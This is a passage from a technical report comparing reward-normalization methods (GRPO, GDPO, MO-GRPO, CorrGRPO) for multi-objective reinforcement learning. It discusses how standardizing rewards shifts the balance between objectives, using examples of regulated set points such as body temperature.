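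Compressing extreme values is sensible if they are mostly errors, but an extreme value of a regulated variable may be an emergency. A plan that would bring a patient's temperature to 42 °C should stand far apart from plans that leave it between 37 and 38 °C, and compression narrows that gap.

Standardizing each reward separately also double-counts rewards that measure the same thing. MO-GRPO's theorem covers this case. Suppose a robot has three standardized penalties. Two come from thermometers on the same motor and always agree, and the third, for its job queue, is unrelated to them. Each motor penalty has a correlation of 0.89 with the advantage and the queue penalty has a correlation of 0.45, so adding the second thermometer has halved the queue's relative influence.

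To correct for this, Bai and colleagues follow their order-based scaling with the same adjustment for correlations that Mahalanobis distance uses. In a small model, the two steps together raised an instruction-following score from 78.56 with GDPO to 83.55, but lowered a creative-writing score from 24.0 to 21.5. In a much larger model, creative writing improved over GRPO, and results in mathematics and coding were mixed. The adjustment also has the drawback noted for Mahalanobis distance, since two correlated deviations may do separate kinds of harm.

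### Objectives that are easy or already mastered

Equal scales don't make objectives equally hard to learn. Liu and colleagues trained models to solve mathematics problems correctly in no more than 4,000 tokens. The rewards for correctness and length were each either 0 or 1, so they had the same range. A small model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while its accuracy dropped before partly recovering. This happened with GDPO as well as GRPO.

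In a larger model, reducing the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers to competition problems by no more than 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit. A designer who halved a weight and saw little change might wrongly conclude that the variable didn't affect the agent.

Giving the length reward only when the answer was also correct worked better. With GDPO, accuracy on the competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. This condition acts much like a priority order with a threshold, and it works because correctness is easy to check for each answer.

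Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, point out that an objective can keep pulling on the model after it has almost reached its maximum. If a few answers still fall short, standardizing restores the reward to full strength. They multiply each reward's weight by

$$(1 - s_k)^{\gamma}, \qquad s_k = \frac{\bar r_k - r_k^{\min}}{r_k^{\max} - r_k^{\min}}$$

where $\bar r_k$ is the reward's current average and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the discount. With $\gamma = 0.75$, a length reward at 95% of its range gets about a sixth of the weight of a correctness reward at 40%.

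The discount improved accuracy over GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics problems. It also produced more overlong answers in 10 of them, though never more than 1.7%. In a separate test with a stricter length reward, training for brevity reduced accuracy much more. Before training, the model solved 50.0% of the problems from one competition. Afterwards it solved 8.3% with GRPO, 22.2% with GDPO and 28.3% with the discount. Separate standardization reduced the loss of accuracy but was far from preventing it.

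A squared penalty already provides such a discount. When a deviation halves, the value of a further small correction also halves, so an agent gives less weight to variables that are nearly on target. Standardizing within a group removes this useful property, and adding the discount partly restores it.

The discount also depends on the limits $r_k^{\min}$ and $r_k^{\max}$, which someone must choose. Suppose the temperature reward falls in proportion to the fever. If the worst case is set at a fever of 5 °C, a fever of 2 °C leaves the reward at 60% of its range. If a cautious designer sets the worst case at 20 °C, the same fever leaves it at 90%, and the method treats temperature as nearly mastered. The weight on temperature then falls by almost two-thirds, so the fever gets less attention because the range was badly chosen.

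### Is the raw scale an accident or information?

Robot designers often choose the sizes of their rewards deliberately. A walking robot may get a large reward for moving forward and a small penalty for using its motors, because saving energy matters less than moving forward. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* argues that standardizing each reward component would erase these relative scales, so its method divides all the components by one common number.

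The method deals with neglect in another way. It calculates a separate update for each reward. If the update for a secondary reward, such as saving energy, would undo progress on the main task, the method removes the conflicting part:

$$g_i \leftarrow g_i - \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\lVert g_j \rVert^2}\, g_j$$

Here $g_i$ is the secondary update and $g_j$ is the main one. Multiplying the main reward by 10 doesn't change how much of $g_i$ is kept, because the formula depends only on the direction of $g_j$. But the final step adds the updates, so the sizes of the rewards still affect the balance. The method did better on average than the standard algorithm on 13 simulated robot tasks, with larger gains where objectives conflicted more. That comparison supports the method as a whole but doesn't show whether preserving the ratios contributed to the gains.

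*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for keeping the designer's ratios. Its method leaves the total reward as it is and changes only the number that GRPO divides by, replacing the standard deviation with the square root of the sum of all the correlations between rewards. For any one prompt, the rewards push the model in the same direction as under GRPO but with a different strength, so a reward that GRPO neglects within a group stays neglected.

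Hu and colleagues, an outside team, tested this on programming with seven rewards, whose weights ran from 0.60 for passing every test to 0.05 for correct formatting. The largest model's average score on four benchmarks was 51.49% with CorrGRPO, 48.88% with GDPO and 47.28% with GRPO. In the three smaller models, GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 percentage points of each other, so separate standardization made almost no difference there. Because correlations have no units, CorrGRPO's divisor doesn't correct for the overall scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 10 makes every advantage ten times as large, which GRPO's divisor would prevent.

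The disagreement depends on where the raw scale came from. Readability varied more than translation accuracy because of an accident of two scoring programs, and removing that difference helped. The weights of 0.60 and 0.05 in the programming test were chosen deliberately, as is a physician's tolerance of 0.5 °C. To tell the two cases apart, a designer can ask whether anyone would defend the ratio if the agent's behaviour were challenged. The output of a learned scoring model usually fails this test. If some rewards pass and others fail, the designer can rescale only those that fail.

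Several of these teams propose a compromise of standardizing first and applying the designer's weights afterwards. MO-GRPO recommends this for objectives with unequal priorities, such as safety and style. It restores the intended priority between variables, but not the information about how serious each situation is. If the agent's sampled plans for the patient are all either cooling or eating, standardizing within the group makes the two tie, as would any scale taken from the current options. With a weight of 2 on temperature, the agent then learns to cool every time, even when the fever is 0.1 °C and glucose is dangerously low. Only a scale that stays the same across situations can prevent this, whether it comes from stated tolerances or frozen statistics.

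### From maximized rewards to set points

The rewards in these experiments are mostly things a developer wants more of, or limits that an answer should not exceed. The nearest thing to a set point is a test in MO-GRPO where each answer should be about as long as a reference text. The length reward is

$$R_{\text{len}} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{L}{0.9\,L_{\text{ref}}} & L < 0.9\,L_{\text{ref}} \\[2ex] 1 & 0.9\,L_{\text{ref}} \le L \le 1.1\,L_{\text{ref}} \\[1ex] \dfrac{1.1\,L_{\text{ref}}}{L} & L > 1.1\,L_{\text{ref}} \end{cases}$$

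where $L$ is the length of the answer and $L_{\text{ref}}$ that of the reference. In this report's terms, the set point has a dead band of 10% on each side. A second reward scored the general quality of the answer and tended to favour longer ones, so the two were in conflict.

| Model | Training | Quality | Length reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 5.55 | 0.42 |
| Qwen | GRPO | 5.81 | 0.36 |
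| Qwen | MO-GRPO | 5.51 | 0.44 |
| Llama | None | 5.26 | 0.42 |
| Llama | GRPO | 5.56 | 0.37 |
| Llama | MO-GRPO | 5.28 | 0.42 |

Under GRPO, quality improved but length drifted further from its target, as the theorem would predict if quality varied more than length. MO-GRPO stopped the drift, but it barely brought length closer to the target and barely changed quality. A length reward of 0.44 corresponds to an answer about 0.4 or 2.5 times as long as the reference, so the model was still far from regulating its length.

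The researchers regard staying close to the original model as the best outcome when two important rewards conflict. Their own formula suggests a less favourable explanation. For two standardized rewards with correlation $\rho$, each has a correlation with the advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + \rho}{2}}$$

If the correlation $\rho$ between two rewards is −0.8, the average of their standardized scores has a standard deviation of only 0.32. When almost every answer that is better on one reward is worse on the other, the scores nearly cancel and the model has little to learn from. An animal choosing between shade and food often faces the same trade-off, and it needs to know which deviation is more serious.

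GRPO also compares answers with one another, not with a target. If none of the sampled plans for the patient includes cooling, the temperature is 39 °C in all of them and its standard deviation is zero. The standardized score is then undefined and is usually set to zero, so the fever contributes nothing. The same would happen at 41 °C. Rescaling can't fix this, because the agent first has to try an action that lowers the temperature. Better exploration would help, and so would comparing each state directly with its set point, as Keramati and Gutkin's model does.

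The comparison is weaker still because a regulated variable carries its deviation forward, whereas in the translation and mathematics experiments a poor answer to one prompt doesn't make the next one harder. If a robot neglects a motor's temperature for an hour, it has a hotter motor and fewer good options. Experiments on single answers can't show whether normalization would respond to that in time. A much better test would use agents that regulate several lasting quantities, with one variable deliberately given the wrong unit.
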